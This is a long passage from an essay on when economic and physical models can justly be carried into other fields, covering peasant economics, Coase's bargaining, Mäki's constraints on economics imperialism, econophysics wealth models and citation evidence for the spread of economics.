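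A dispute about peasants shows more clearly what close contact with a subject can add. In *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976), James Scott argued that people living near starvation put survival before profit. They avoid new methods that would raise the average harvest but might fail, and they share food with neighbours whose help they may need later. They judge a tax by how much it leaves them rather than how much it takes. Samuel Popkin replied in *The Rational Peasant* that peasants maximise profits like everybody else. He expected sharing customs to break down because each peasant could accept help without giving any. Sensible peasants would therefore rely on their own savings and better farming.

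The two accounts lead to different predictions. Suppose a family needs 80 sacks of rice a year, and its harvest is equally likely to be 100 sacks or 200. It can pay either a fixed tax of 30 sacks or a graduated tax of 70 per cent on everything above 100 sacks. The graduated tax takes 35 sacks on average, so a family that maximises its average income will prefer the fixed tax. But after a bad harvest the fixed tax leaves the family with 70 sacks, too few to live on, while the graduated tax takes nothing. Scott's peasants would therefore choose the graduated tax, even though it takes more on average.

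An economist can easily put these peasants into a model. If utility drops steeply below 80 sacks, a family that maximises its expected utility will choose the graduated tax. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that Scott's own explanation also relies on calculation, since his peasants cooperate because they realise they might not survive otherwise. The case therefore counts against the assumption that people maximise profits, not against maximisation in general. But a researcher has to learn about the 80 sacks before putting them into the model, and one who starts from profit has no reason to ask about them.

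The same thing can happen in research on company boards. Sociologists had proposed that managers dominate the board, that outsiders such as bankers do, or that the two groups together dominate the market. Economists generally held that the market disciplines everyone, so it hardly matters who sits on the board. Hirsch and colleagues thought each view was right in some periods and circumstances. An economist who considered only market discipline would not have asked when the other views were right.

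The sociologists also had an interest in the outcome. A passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Economics as Sociology's Other (More Temperate Version)* (2009) lists their article among the founding papers of a new economic sociology, whose authors justified their work as a challenge to economics. But the sociologists conceded that researchers who refuse to go beyond their data produce only narrative, and that scientific progress may need both clean models and dirty hands.

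Their warning applies to all portable tools, because anyone can use one on a subject without having any data on it. But the fault lies in how researchers choose to spend their time, since someone who uses a theorem can also do fieldwork.

### An assumption that changes its role

Milton Friedman told critics of unrealistic assumptions to judge a theory by its predictions instead. Coase disliked this idea from the time he heard Friedman present it in London, a couple of years before Friedman's essay on it appeared. An article in ProMarket quotes Coase's view that the purpose of a theory is "to give you an insight into what is going on", which requires reasonably realistic assumptions. The philosopher Alan Musgrave made a more precise objection.

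Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, argued that Friedman had failed to distinguish three types of assumption. A negligibility assumption states that some factor has too little effect to matter. A domain assumption states where a theory applies. A heuristic assumption only simplifies the logic while the theorist is developing the theory. In Friedman's example of the falling ball, the assumption that the air can be ignored is a true negligibility assumption.

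Musgrave concluded that Friedman was wrong about all three types of assumption when he said that more significant theories have more unrealistic ones. He also conjectured that, under criticism, a negligibility assumption may turn into a domain assumption and then into a merely heuristic one without anyone noticing.

Coase's analysis of bargaining shows how this can happen when a model is applied in a new setting. On the ranch and the wheat farm, a $50 fence that prevents $80 of damage goes up whichever neighbour bears the loss. Suppose only the rancher can build it, so a farmer who bears the loss has to pay him to build it. The two gain $30 between them, or $20 if negotiating costs each $5. The fence still goes up, so an economist who ignores negotiating costs gets the right answer.

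We can apply the model to Stigler's factory by assuming that its smoke does $10 of damage to each of the 5,000 households, or $50,000 in all. A filter costs $30,000, so installing it would produce a gain of $20,000. If the law makes the owner pay for the damage, he will install the filter. If the law allows the smoke, the households would have to pay him to install it. Negotiating would cost them $5 each, or $25,000 in all, which is more than the gain, so the smoke will continue. The cost per household is the same as the cost to each party on the ranch, but here an economist who ignores it gets the wrong answer when the law allows the smoke.

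A defender may reasonably reply that the theory applies only where bargaining costs are negligible. This turns a claim that those costs are negligible into a condition for using the theory, so someone has to check that each new case meets it. If critics then show that bargaining costs are usually high, the defender may say that ignoring them was just a first step. In that case, nobody can rely on the theory to predict what will happen with the smoke until it accounts for those costs.

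According to Cameron, Coase wanted to show that the law would have no purpose in a world without bargaining costs, as a first step towards getting economists to study those costs. To his disappointment, they concentrated on the world without them.

Hirsch and colleagues quote a similar complaint about taxes. Free-market economists had predicted that higher taxes would reduce investment. When critics pointed out that American investment rates had held steady or risen slightly from 1948 to 1980 while taxes went up, the economists answered that investment would eventually fall if taxes rose far enough. The critics saw this as a retreat to an irrefutable claim. Their criticism is partly fair, but investment might have risen more if taxes had stayed low, and a comparison over time cannot rule this out.

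Friedman's supporters still have some defences. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, finds a mixture of inconsistent positions in the famous essay, so refuting one need not refute the others. Modellers can also test how much a doubtful assumption matters through robustness analysis, in which they change the assumption and check whether the result still holds. Fuller (2025) notes that many philosophers consider this a plausible solution to the problem of unrealistic assumptions. For example, the ranch bargain still pays as long as negotiating costs each side less than $15, while the smoke bargain pays only if negotiating costs less than $4 a household.

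Such a check helps only if the modeller varies the right assumption. Some households may refuse to contribute, hoping their neighbours will pay, and changing the $5 figure would not reveal this. Musgrave wrote about economics, but his point applies to any formal tool that rests on idealisations.

### Rigour and the origins of a method

The critics so far have accepted that economics is rigorous but objected to what it gives up to be so. The economist Fine, at SOAS in London, denies that it is rigorous. He says that economists use a narrow range of mathematics, mostly calculus and statistics, and that they tend to state a theory's limits and then ignore them. He argues that they keep using their usual utility and production functions even when these conflict with rigour.

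One of Fine's examples is equilibrium. Theorists have found conditions under which some set of prices balances supply and demand in every market at once. But they cannot guarantee in general that there is only one such set, or that prices will move towards it. Fine complains that economists assume these problems away. Situations outside markets can also have more than one equilibrium. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, because nobody wants to switch sides alone. Knowing that drivers want to avoid collisions therefore does not tell a visitor which side to use.

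Another example is the production function, which relates output to the amounts of labour and capital used. Critics at Cambridge in England argued that economists cannot in general add up different machines into one quantity of capital without already knowing prices and profits. Paul Samuelson, replying for the mainstream in 1966, accepted that this caused trouble for the older theory. Fine says that mainstream economists carried on as though they had nothing to learn from the criticism.

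The historian of economics Roger Backhouse has defended economists by describing their models as instruments for solving problems. An instrument can be useful even if its foundations are untidy. Fine had also based an argument on paradoxes in the foundations of mathematics, and one commentator replied that neither bridges nor economic theories fall down because of such paradoxes. This is a good answer to Fine's argument, but it is less help to someone like Lazear, who credits the success of economics to its rigour as well as its usefulness.

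Fine's complaint about capital applies only to economics, but his complaint that people state limitations and then forget them could apply to users of any formal tool. Forgetting is more likely when a tool moves easily between fields. Gerard Debreu, who with Kenneth Arrow proved some of the central theorems about equilibrium, wrote in 1986 that the mathematical form of such a theory is completely separate from its economic content. If one removes the interpretation, the structure must still stand. This separation lets others reinterpret the structure, but it also makes it easy to forget the warnings attached to the original interpretation.

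In 1994 Arrow argued that economists cannot in practice explain everything by starting from individuals, because they always have to take something social as given, such as a price system or the rules of a game. Economists who study a market can often do this safely. But when they apply the same theory to a family or a village, the rules they take as given may be what most needs explaining.

The philosopher John Dupré argues that a method shaped by one subject distorts another. A study of family life by the sociologist Arlie Hochschild, which Hirsch and colleagues discuss, suggests how this can happen. Hochschild found that some people's stated beliefs about dividing work between husband and wife contradicted their deeper feelings. An economist who uses Becker's theory of the family gives each person a consistent ranking of the possible arrangements. This may do little harm when people choose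 between brands of soap, but here it would remove the contradiction that Hochschild wanted to study.

Dupré's argument depends on showing such a distortion in each case, because a method's origin is a reason to check for distortion but doesn't prove it. Probability theory, for example, began with games of chance but has served insurance and physics well. As Mäki points out, most scientists and philosophers consider extending a theory to new phenomena an achievement, and few people speak of imperialism when neuroscientists or evolutionary theorists do it.

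The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, another founder of law and economics, has suggested how to make that check. According to Wang's *Law in the Economy*, one begins with the legal world as lawyers describe it and asks whether economic theory can explain it. If it can't, one asks whether the description is accurate, and then whether economists could revise the theory to fit, rather than concluding that the law is irrational. An outsider who works this way needs the specialists from the start, because the method begins with their description.

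### What economic historians stopped asking

Stigler, a supporter of economics imperialism, provides some of the best evidence for the critics. He had no doubt that economists had improved the study of slavery. In 1958 Alfred Conrad and John Meyer compared what slaveholders paid for slaves with what they earned from them, and found a return of about 6 per cent, similar to that on other investments. Many had believed that slavery was unprofitable. Later studies generally confirmed that it was economically viable.

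Stigler thought that the main task of economic historians was to explain change, such as why a nation industrialises, or why America dominated the age of clipper ships but not the age of steamships. Economic theory usually takes the institutions of a period as given, so it does little to explain how they change. Historians who relied on it therefore tended to study how an economy was organised at one time. Fogel and Engerman's book on slavery, for example, described the institution in detail but did not explain how it had changed over the decades before the Civil War.

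Stigler rejected the argument that, because older economic historians had no theory of change either, the newcomers had done the subject no harm. He wrote that attention to problems that did not fit the theory appeared "to have diminished appreciably", and he feared that economic history was becoming a branch of the economics of industry that happened to use older data.

He offered no count of articles, so this is one informed man's impression. But it went against his own side, and he still expected traditional literary histories of slavery to become embarrassing within a generation. The danger he described also exists outside economics. Any tool that reliably answers some questions gives researchers a reason to neglect others, and checking the answers would not reveal the loss, because they might all be correct.

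## When moving a model between fields is justified

Some philosophers of science ask what would justify a particular transfer between fields, rather than defending or condemning economics imperialism as a whole. Mäki proposes three constraints for economists who try to explain what another discipline studies. In *Models on the Move*, Bradley and Thébault (2019) add a different requirement for models whose terms come to stand for something new.

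### Common premises or common causes

Mäki's ontological constraint rests on a distinction between two ways of unifying facts. Derivational unification means deriving many kinds of facts from a few premises, whether or not the premises describe real causes. Ontological unification means showing that seemingly different phenomena come from the same real causes, as physicists did when they found that light is an electromagnetic phenomenon. Mäki thinks economics imperialism is justified if it achieves ontological unification, but not if it achieves only derivational unification.

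Becker's equation for the cost of time could explain people's behaviour or only summarise it. If well-paid people have fewer children and choose less time-consuming leisure because an hour costs them more, as Becker argued, the equation shows that two apparently unrelated facts have one cause. If they have fewer children only because they marry later, the equation still gives the right answer about family size, but for the wrong reason. An economist could then use it to summarise the facts, but not to predict what a childcare subsidy would do.

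For Aumann, derivational unification was enough. He wrote that theorists are "not trying to get at the truth, or even to approximate to it", but to organise their thoughts and observations usefully. He was attracted to the idea that people settle for an option that is good enough, which economists call satisficing, but considered it next to useless because hardly any theory had come of it. Under Mäki's constraint, this lack of theory would not count against satisficing if people really choose that way.

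Researchers often do not know which kind of unification they have achieved, and Mäki advises them to suspend judgement until they do. They should reject an extension if they have good reason to think that the causes differ. He reads Coase's doubts about doing economics without prices as an argument of this kind.

### Important facts and weak tests

Mäki's pragmatic constraint is that we should judge a theory by the importance of the facts it explains as well as their number. Suppose a sociological theory explains three kinds of fact, F1, F2 and F3. An economic theory that explains these and also F4 and F5 looks better. If the economic theory instead explains F2 to F5 but not F1, it still explains four kinds of fact to its rival's three, but anyone who chooses it loses the explanation of F1.

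Both theories explain F2 and F3, so the choice depends on whether F1 matters more than F4 and F5 together. If F1 is why revolutions happen, and F4 and F5 are how people brush teeth and wash dishes, a funder should prefer the sociological theory. Mäki leaves open whether researchers, their profession, funding bodies or voters should judge what is important.

He thinks that economics typically expands by taking in new facts without absorbing the theories that others already had, which makes this judgement necessary. The speed of progress needs to be weighed in a similar way. Becker told an interviewer that sociologists were more willing than economists to take on big questions, where progress was slow. He thought economics might have progressed partly because economists worked on narrow questions.

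Economists should be only as confident as their tests allow. Testing an economic theory also requires many other assumptions, such as what people know and how accurate the data are, so a failed prediction could mean that either the theory or one of these assumptions is wrong. For example, an economist who found that executions did not reduce murders could conclude that murderers do not weigh the consequences, or only that they misjudge the risk. Becker conceded in an interview that he seldom saw decisive evidence against rationality, because the idea is flexible and the data are often limited.

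Mäki accepts Becker's commitment to rationality as long as Becker remains open to rival explanations. He objects to economists who claim to have superior theories and methods and refuse to consider others, and he thinks parts of Lazear's essay come close to this. The critics must also remain open to rival explanations, since theories are hard to test in every social science.

### Voters without a common motive

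Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2010), in *Economics Imperialism and Solution Concepts in Political Science*, tested the ontological constraint on rational-choice political science, which studies voters, parties and legislatures with models of choice like those in economics. If the constraint works, it should be possible to tell whether the models in the two disciplines describe a common cause, with self-interest the obvious candidate.

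Some models do assume that voters pursue their own interests, and these models have a well-known difficulty explaining why millions of people vote. Suppose a voter would gain $1,000 if her party won, and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election. Her expected gain from voting is a tenth of a cent, which is too little to justify the trip to the polling station.

Many other models assume only that each voter ranks the options consistently. Such a model works the same way whether the ranking reflects greed, loyalty or spite, so it cannot show that voters and shoppers have the same motives. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen conclude that economics and rational-choice political science share research heuristics but do not depend on a common cause. These heuristics are habits of posing and tackling problems, especially the habit of asking whether a system could be in equilibrium.

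Theorists of markets looked for conditions under which an equilibrium exists, while theorists of voting typically proved that there is none. Suppose that voter A ranks three policies in the order X, Y, Z, voter B ranks them Y, Z, X, and voter C ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so a majority would vote to replace whichever policy they adopt.

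Taken literally, this suggests that legislatures with such preferences should keep changing their minds, which they seldom seem to do. Political scientists therefore began to ask which rules keep legislatures stable. One of them, Van Mill, studied the American Continental Congress of 1774 to 1789, which had almost none of the procedural rules of a modern parliament. It kept returning to the question of where to meet. The theory was useful here even though its apparent prediction about most legislatures was wrong.

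Kuorikoski and Lehtinen therefore find the ontological constraint hard to apply. Requiring the same motives in both fields could rule out useful work like this, while requiring only a similar structure would rule out nothing, because almost any system could have an equilibrium. They would rather judge models by empirical tests and by whether the research produces worthwhile results. This is a good objection to using the constraint to decide which projects to start, but the constraint still applies to a researcher who claims to explain why people voted as they did, since that is a claim about causes.

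### Extending a model or changing its meaning

Economists have explained why cities form by supposing that each firm weighs the cost of transporting its goods against the higher wages it must pay where many firms compete for workers. They treat choosing a location as the same kind of decision as choosing a price. Bradley and Thébault call this imperialism because the economists apply the model to a new subject without changing what the model means. The model's original justification must therefore also cover the new subject.

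Model migration, by contrast, means moving a model to a new field by changing what its terms stand for. A physicist who uses equations about gases to study trade does not believe that the same causes explain how people and molecules behave. The model would fail Mäki's ontological constraint because it lacks a common cause, even though nobody had claimed there was one. But the physicist cannot rely on the original justification, because it was about molecules. Each idealisation in the old model has a counterpart in the new one, which the modeller has to justify with facts about the new subject. Bradley and Thébault call this re-sanctioning.

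In their view, whether a transfer is imperialism or migration depends on what the modellers believe. Augustin Fresnel explained light as waves in an undetected fluid, the ether. The ether does not exist, but Fresnel believed it did, so he was extending the theory of waves in ordinary fluids. If he had borrowed the equations without believing in the fluid, he would have been migrating the model and would have needed other grounds for using it.

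### Gas molecules as traders

In 1872 Ludwig Boltzmann modelled the molecules of a gas as a very large number of hard spheres that exchange energy when they collide. Whatever speeds the molecules start with, their speeds settle into a predictable distribution. In 2000 the physicists Adrian Drăgulescu and Victor Yakovenko adapted the model, replacing molecules with traders and energy with money. Bradley and Thébault use this version as a main example of migration.

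At each step, two traders meet, pool all their money and split it at random. If they arrive with *mᵢ* and *mⱼ*, they leave with

*ε*(*mᵢ* + *mⱼ*) and (1 − *ε*)(*mᵢ* + *mⱼ*)

where *ε* is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose everyone starts with $100. The first two traders pool $200, and if *ε* is 0.3, they leave with $60 and $140. If the luckier one then meets somebody who still has $100, they pool $240. If *ε* is now 0.75, she leaves with $180 and the other trader with $60.

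After enough trades, individuals still gain and lose money, but the overall distribution stops changing. Since every split is equally likely, two traders with $200 between them are as likely to have $20 and $180 as to have $100 each. In a large population, the chance of finding such a pair is the chance of one amount multiplied by the chance of the other. So the chance of $20 times the chance of $180 must equal the square of the chance of $100, and the same rule applies to every other total.

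An exponential distribution has this property, because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and 20 + 180 = 100 + 100. If *T* is the average amount of money per trader, the share of traders with more than *m* is *e*^(−*m*/*T*), where *e* is about 2.718. The share with more than twice the average is *e*⁻², or about 13.5 per cent. These traders hold about 41 per cent of all the money, while about 63 per cent of traders have less than the average. Since all the traders follow the same rule, this inequality is due entirely to luck.

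Bradley and Thébault report that the bottom 80 to 90 per cent of real wealth distributions have an exponential form. The top does not, because large fortunes are much more common than an exponential distribution allows. In the model, only about one trader in 22,000 has more than ten times the average wealth. An extended version, in which traders save some of their money, can also reproduce the upper end. According to Bradley and Thébault, traditional economic theories have largely failed to reproduce these patterns, so economists have some reason to consider the physicists' model.

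### What the fit leaves unsettled

Four economists were sympathetic to econophysics, the application of methods from physics to economic questions, but had serious doubts about models of this kind. In *Worrying trends in econophysics*, Gallegati, Keen, Lux and colleagues (2006) complained that physicists were unaware of economists' work, resisted more rigorous statistics and expected to find universal regularities in economic life. They were most concerned about the assumption of conservation, under which traders exchange money without changing the total, just as colliding molecules exchange energy. In an industrial economy, however, people produce things, so total income can grow. They accepted that conservation might be a reasonable approximation for hunter-gatherers.

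When a customer pays a baker $3 for a loaf, their combined cash stays the same. But the baker has made something new and earned income by selling it. The objection is therefore much stronger against a model of income or wealth than against a model of cash.

Bradley and Thébault quote the economists' conclusion that any agreement between such models and the data is spurious. Economists were now criticising physicists for unrealistic assumptions, much as sociologists had criticised economists. The physicists could have answered as Friedman did.

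In *Response to worrying trends in econophysics*, the econophysicist McCauley agreed with most of the criticism, which he had long made himself, but only partly with the proposed remedy. *Why Money Trickles Up* (2011), a defence of the physicists' approach, is less conciliatory. It replies that the universal regularities were there all along, and that a theory that needs statistics to prove it is not good enough. This is a poor answer to the complaint about statistics, because someone has to establish that the regularities are there.

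Bradley and Thébault accept that economists had reasonable grounds for doubt. But they argue that a model may have a new justification even if it has lost its old one, so sceptics should wait until someone has looked for one. They also think the economists overlooked arguably the model's most important idealisation, that every exchange involves exactly two parties.

Physicists can justify the idealisation that gas molecules collide only in pairs. In a very thin gas, molecules hardly ever collide, and in a very dense one, collisions often involve three or more molecules. At densities in between, nearly all collisions involve two, and the gases that physicists want to study on earth are in this range. Traders have no corresponding density, so an economist needs a different reason for assuming that people trade in pairs.

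One possible reason is that a transaction among many people may break down into transactions between two people. For example, an employer who pays fifty workers makes fifty separate payments. An auction is harder to break down this way because the winner's payment depends on the other bids. To justify the assumption again, someone would have to show that such cases are rare or have little effect on the distribution.

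The other idealisations also need defending. A modeller might be able to defend conservation for cash over a few months, but defending it for wealth over a generation would be much harder. People also don't risk all their money in every purchase, so the modeller would have to show that the result still holds when they risk only part of it. The modeller would also have to show that the many reasons why some people gain and others lose average out like chance.

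Two of the four critics reviewed econophysics again ten years later. Ormerod (2016), in *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"*, wrote that it had added important knowledge but still had little influence on economists or policy makers. He thought physicists' unfamiliarity with economics and their weak statistics were still holding it back. Gallegati (2016), in *Beyond econophysics (not to mention mainstream economics)*, was more generous about the results, including those on income and wealth, which he said mainstream economics could not explain. But he wanted a new kind of physics based on social dynamics. So at least one of the critics came to value some of the field's results but still doubted that physicists could carry the old theory over unchanged.

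### What modellers usually change

Philosophers who have studied other transfers find that modellers often change the models substantially. Herfeld's *Model Transfer in Science* surveys this work, and Herfeld and Peruzzi's *Model Transfer as a Case of Interdisciplinary Research in Science* (2026) sketches a classification of the changes that make a model usable in a new field. Sometimes the equations keep their form but their variables stand for different quantities. Humphreys's *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines* (2019) gives an example that started with a model of fish.

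Towards the end of the First World War, when there was less fishing in the upper Adriatic, the number of predatory fish rose. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with two equations, which Alfred Lotka also derived from more general principles:

d*x*/d*t* = (*a* − *by*)*x*

d*y*/d*t* = (−*c* + *kx*)*y*

Here *x* is the number of prey, *y* is the number of predators, and the left-hand sides are their rates of change. The prey multiply at rate *a* without predators, and the predators die off at rate *c* without prey. The terms containing *b* and *k* describe encounters between the two, which reduce the number of prey and increase the number of predators. Both populations therefore rise and fall, with the predators lagging behind the prey.

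In 1967 the economist Richard Goodwin used equations of this form to model booms and slumps. The employment rate replaced the prey, and wages' share of national income replaced the predators. When most people have jobs, workers are scarce and wages' share rises. This reduces profits and investment, so employment falls and wages' share stops growing. In Goodwin's model, the quantities that correspond to Volterra's constants *a*, *b*, *c* and *k* depend on other economic variables.

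Goodwin saw the analogy with fish, but he derived his equations from assumptions about the economy, so Humphreys does not count the case as the transfer of a ready-made model. Economists learned from biology how to solve and approximate such equations. Goodwin still had to defend his assumptions about wages and investment, but not any assumptions about fish.

In other cases the concepts change. According to Herfeld, biologists who adopted game theory first reinterpreted players, strategies and payoffs, then gradually replaced them with concepts of their own. A payoff came to mean reproductive success. Economists changed rational-choice models very little when they applied them to crime, addiction and marriage, which they knew less well than their own subject. The biologists were working within their own field. This difference fits Coase's view that specialists can adapt a technique to their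 subject, though two examples do not establish a rule.

The receiving field may also have to change. Herfeld discusses a "landing zone", a way of describing the new subject that gives the model's terms something to refer to. Political scientists had to reconsider which methods they accepted before they could use game theory. Changing the field in this way can lead to new concepts, but specialists may see it as a threat to the concepts they already have.

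Davis (2010), in *Mäki on Economics Imperialism*, points out that economists have also taken up psychology, laboratory experiments and ideas from physics and biology since the 1980s. But according to Herfeld, they have been more willing to accept models that fit their own commitments, such as equilibrium. This may help explain why econophysics had so little influence on them, whatever the merits of its models. Herfeld also notes that philosophers have mostly studied successful transfers, so it is hard to say which changes distinguish these from the failures.

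### Checking assumptions in advance

Researchers can apply two of Mäki's constraints before they move a model. They can ask how important the new facts are and moderate their claims if they expect the tests to be weak. The ontological constraint is much harder to apply in advance, because the research is often supposed to find out whether two phenomena have the same causes. Mäki says that determining whether the constraints have been met is at least as difficult as meeting them.

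Davis doubts that any research programme in economics could meet these constraints. Becker explained the traditional division of labour at home by treating family members as rational maximisers with different skills, while other economists explained it as the result of bargaining between husband and wife. Davis argues that if economists disagree about what happens in a household, it is unclear how any one account could satisfy the ontological constraint. But one of the accounts may still be right, even though economists have not settled the question. Davis thinks it would be too strong to conclude that economics imperialism is never justified. He would rather study historically how research programmes meet resistance and adapt to it, but then most of the judgement could be made only afterwards.

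Humphreys offers a check that researchers can make earlier. Many models follow from a few explicit assumptions, so a researcher can test those assumptions directly in the new field instead of relying on an analogy or on how well the results fit. One of his examples is a network model in which new links go mostly to nodes that already have many. In Derek de Solla Price's version, from 1976, the chance that an article receives the next citation is proportional to the number it already has. If there are only three articles, with 60, 30 and 10 citations, the next citation has a 60 per cent chance of going to the first.

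The model predicts that a few articles will collect a very large number of citations. Other processes can produce the same pattern, so finding it would not show that the model is right. In 2005 Sidney Redner tested the model's assumption directly on more than a million citations in the journal *Physical Review*, and confirmed it for articles with up to a hundred citations. Researchers have also applied the model to the World Wide Web, but Humphreys says there is no conclusive evidence that links there form as the model assumes.

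Redner's test shows that researchers can check a model's assumptions separately from its results and find out where those assumptions hold. But his test came 29 years after Price's model, and some checks need data that researchers can collect only after they start using the model.

Researchers can also check only the assumptions they have noticed. The economists who criticised the trading model noticed its assumption of conservation but missed its assumption that people trade in pairs. Bradley and Thébault suggest they missed it because mainstream economists commonly make the same assumption. People who know only the new field may therefore accept an idealisation because it is familiar.

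Humphreys thinks that a scientist who has a list of a model's assumptions needs to know only the new field. That is reasonable if the list is complete. But physicists know why they can ignore collisions of three molecules, and an economist who borrowed only their equations might not realise that this assumption needed a reason. Bradley and Thébault therefore want people trained in the old and new fields to check migrated models together, as happened when a team that included historical linguists adapted a model of viral spread to the history of languages.

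## Whether wide adoption shows that the tools are right

Redner could test the assumption behind Price's model because the citations were on record. Modellers who enter a new field seldom have such a record, and economists have often pointed instead to how many scholars adopted their analyses. This is Lazear's market test. He introduced it to measure whether economics imperialism had succeeded, but he also used it to justify the approach. Ideas about the family that had seemed almost comical twenty years earlier had become standard, so Lazear wrote that the market test "vindicates the use of economics to understand family behavior".

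### The premise that the test needs

That sentence draws a conclusion about how to explain families from a fact about scholars. The inference is sound only if scholars tend to adopt the analysis that explains their subject better. An analysis could also become standard because it is fashionable, easy to teach or good for scholars' careers.

Suppose that half of new tools explain a subject better than the existing approach does. If scholars adopt 80 per cent of the better tools and 10 per cent of the worse ones, eight out of nine adopted tools will be better. If they instead adopt 60 per cent of the worse ones, only four out of seven will be. Adoption is therefore good evidence that a tool is better only where scholars rarely adopt worse ones.

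There are reasons to think scholars discard bad tools. A researcher can build a reputation by showing that a popular model predicts badly. Mistakes also harm some users. Stigler noted that American lawyers hired economists, at good fees, to estimate the lost earnings of injured people. In court, the other side has a strong reason to look for errors in those estimates.

Coase predicted that economists' success in other fields would not last, and the failure of that prediction also supports Lazear. A retrospective published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking after Coase's death calls the prediction "wide of the mark". Economists kept expanding into other fields for more than three decades, and scholars in those fields became more willing to use economists' methods or hire economists. Those scholars had plenty of time to notice if the tools were useless.

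But Coase had predicted that specialists would master the useful tools and outdo the economists, not that the tools were useless. The economists' continued presence in other fields shows that he expected this to happen too soon. He also argued that economists would lose much of their strength when they left the study of prices. Their continued advance counts against that argument only if they advanced by explaining things well, which is the point in dispute.

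Adoption can even make a theory more accurate. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, and the Black-Scholes formula calculates what the option should cost. Lazear reports that market prices now follow the formula closely, and that people's belief in it forces prices to conform to it, "whether they did so before or not". Traders who trust the formula buy options priced below its result and sell those priced above it, which moves prices towards that result. The formula's present accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it described option prices before traders adopted it.

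### What the citation counts measure

Lazear's main figures come from law, where Landes and Posner found that citations of certain economists associated with law and economics had risen nearly eightfold in ten years. The rise shows that lawyers were paying those economists much more attention, but it does not measure what share of legal scholarship drew on economics. If total citations in law journals doubled over that decade, for example, these economists' share rose only about fourfold. A list of people known for their work in the field may also leave out economists whom lawyers had read and then forgotten.

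Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues (2020), in *Inside Job or Deep Impact?*, avoided both problems by measuring shares of citations to whole disciplines. They used a database of journal articles published from 1970 to 2015 and defined each discipline as a group of journals. For economics and sixteen other disciplines, they calculated

*s* = Σ *wⱼsⱼ*

where *sⱼ* is the share of journal *j*'s citations that go to economics, and *wⱼ* is the journal's weight, which depends on how often the leading journals in its own discipline cite it. Suppose that a discipline has two journals. One has a weight of 0.8 and gives economics 10 per cent of its citations, while the other has a weight of 0.2 and gives it 5 per cent. The discipline's share is then 9 per cent.

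The results confirm that economics spread widely. Seven of the sixteen disciplines cited economics more than any other social science, and in two more it tied for first place. Political scientists and sociologists have cited it more than any other outside social science since about 1980. Computer scientists hardly cited it before 1990 but gave it about 1 per cent of their citations in the 2000s. In operations research, which uses mathematics to improve decisions such as how to schedule deliveries, economics' share of citations roughly doubled after the late 1990s, reaching about 13 per cent.

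The study covers sixteen disciplines but not law, so it cannot confirm Lazear's best example. It also leaves out history, because historians publish so much of their work in books.

Scholars in marketing, management, medicine and public health cite psychology more than economics. Anyone who takes citation shares as a measure of explanatory success would therefore have to conclude that psychologists have a better theory of management than economists do, which Lazear would presumably not accept.

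The two routes to success that Lazear describes can also have opposite effects on the figures. Finance is his example of a complete takeover, yet the share of citations that finance journals gave to economics fell from over 40 per cent in the 1970s to just under 30 per cent. Angrist and colleagues count any article in the *Journal of Finance* as finance, whoever wrote it, so economists who move into the field and cite one another there reduce the measured influence of economics. A falling share may therefore mean either that scholars have rejected the economists' tools or that they have absorbed them.

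Citing a paper also does not necessarily mean agreeing with it. Angrist and colleagues count critical citations along with the rest, arguing that even a critic shows that a paper deserves a response. Such a count is a fair measure of influence, but Lazear's inference requires scholars to have accepted the analysis. In a footnote, Lazear cites two sociologists, James Baron and Michael Hannan, who found that sociologists' attention to economics went mostly to human capital theory, which treats education as an investment, and to critiques of it. Angrist and colleagues believe that sociologists' interest has been more than critical, because sociologists have long cited economists' empirical papers far more than their theoretical ones. This is plausible, although sociologists may also cite empirical papers to criticise them.

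Prestige might explain some of the citations. Fourcade, Ollion and Algan argued in 2015 that economics is unusually insular and that the interests of a narrow professional elite shape its research. Angrist and colleagues found that outsiders mostly cite the journals that economists consider central. But among papers that economists cited equally often, other social scientists tended to cite the ones in less central journals more often. One would expect the opposite if outsiders were only deferring to famous journals.

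### Theory, findings and statistical methods

Lazear credits the success of economics to its theory of maximisation, equilibrium and efficiency. Wide adoption can support that theory only if the theory is what other scholars adopted. They might have adopted economists' findings or statistical methods instead.

Angrist and colleagues trained a program to sort about 137,000 economics papers into three styles. Empirical papers estimate something of interest from real data, theoretical papers do not, and econometric papers develop statistical methods. In a sample of 100 papers, the program's classifications matched those of human readers about 80 per cent of the time, almost as often as two readers agreed with each other.

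By 2015, nearly 70 per cent of other social scientists' citations to economics were to empirical papers. The figure was 80 per cent in sociology, and in political science it rose from around 40 per cent in the 1990s to over 60 per cent. Angrist and colleagues suggest that outsiders may find papers without formal models easier to read, and may trust results that depend on data more than results that depend partly on assumptions about behaviour. If they are right, economists kept some of their audience by relying less on the theory that Lazear credits.

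The classification does not settle the matter, because an empirical paper may contain much theory. The program classified a well-known study of international trade by Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum as empirical, though it combines a model with estimates. The dates also partly support Lazear. Political scientists' citations to economics grew fastest in the 1970s and early 1980s, when theory still dominated the discipline. Political scientists may have first paid attention to economics because of its theory and continued to do so because of its data.

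Angrist and colleagues listed the ten papers from each decade that economists cited most, and made similar lists for four groups of other disciplines. Only four papers appear on all five lists, and three of them are about statistical methods. James Heckman showed how to correct for a sample that is not random, as when a researcher knows the wages only of people who chose to work. Jerry Hausman devised a test for whether a statistical model is wrongly specified, and Halbert White devised a way to calculate margins of error when some observations are more scattered than others. None of these methods assumes that people maximise anything. The fourth paper, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes how people's choices under risk depart from the economists' standard theory.

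Two of Lazear's own examples fit this pattern. He says that economists have influenced marketing scholars mainly by encouraging them to use more sophisticated statistics. He also thinks that researchers have probably estimated one equation more often than any other relation in economics:

ln(earnings) = *a* + *r* × (years of schooling)

In Jacob Mincer's earnings equation, an *r* of 0.08 means that each additional year of schooling goes with earnings about 8 per cent higher. Mincer derived the equation from the theory of human capital, but a sociologist can estimate it while believing that people stay at school because their friends do. Another estimate of *r* therefore adds to what we know about earnings without making it more likely that students calculate the return on their education.

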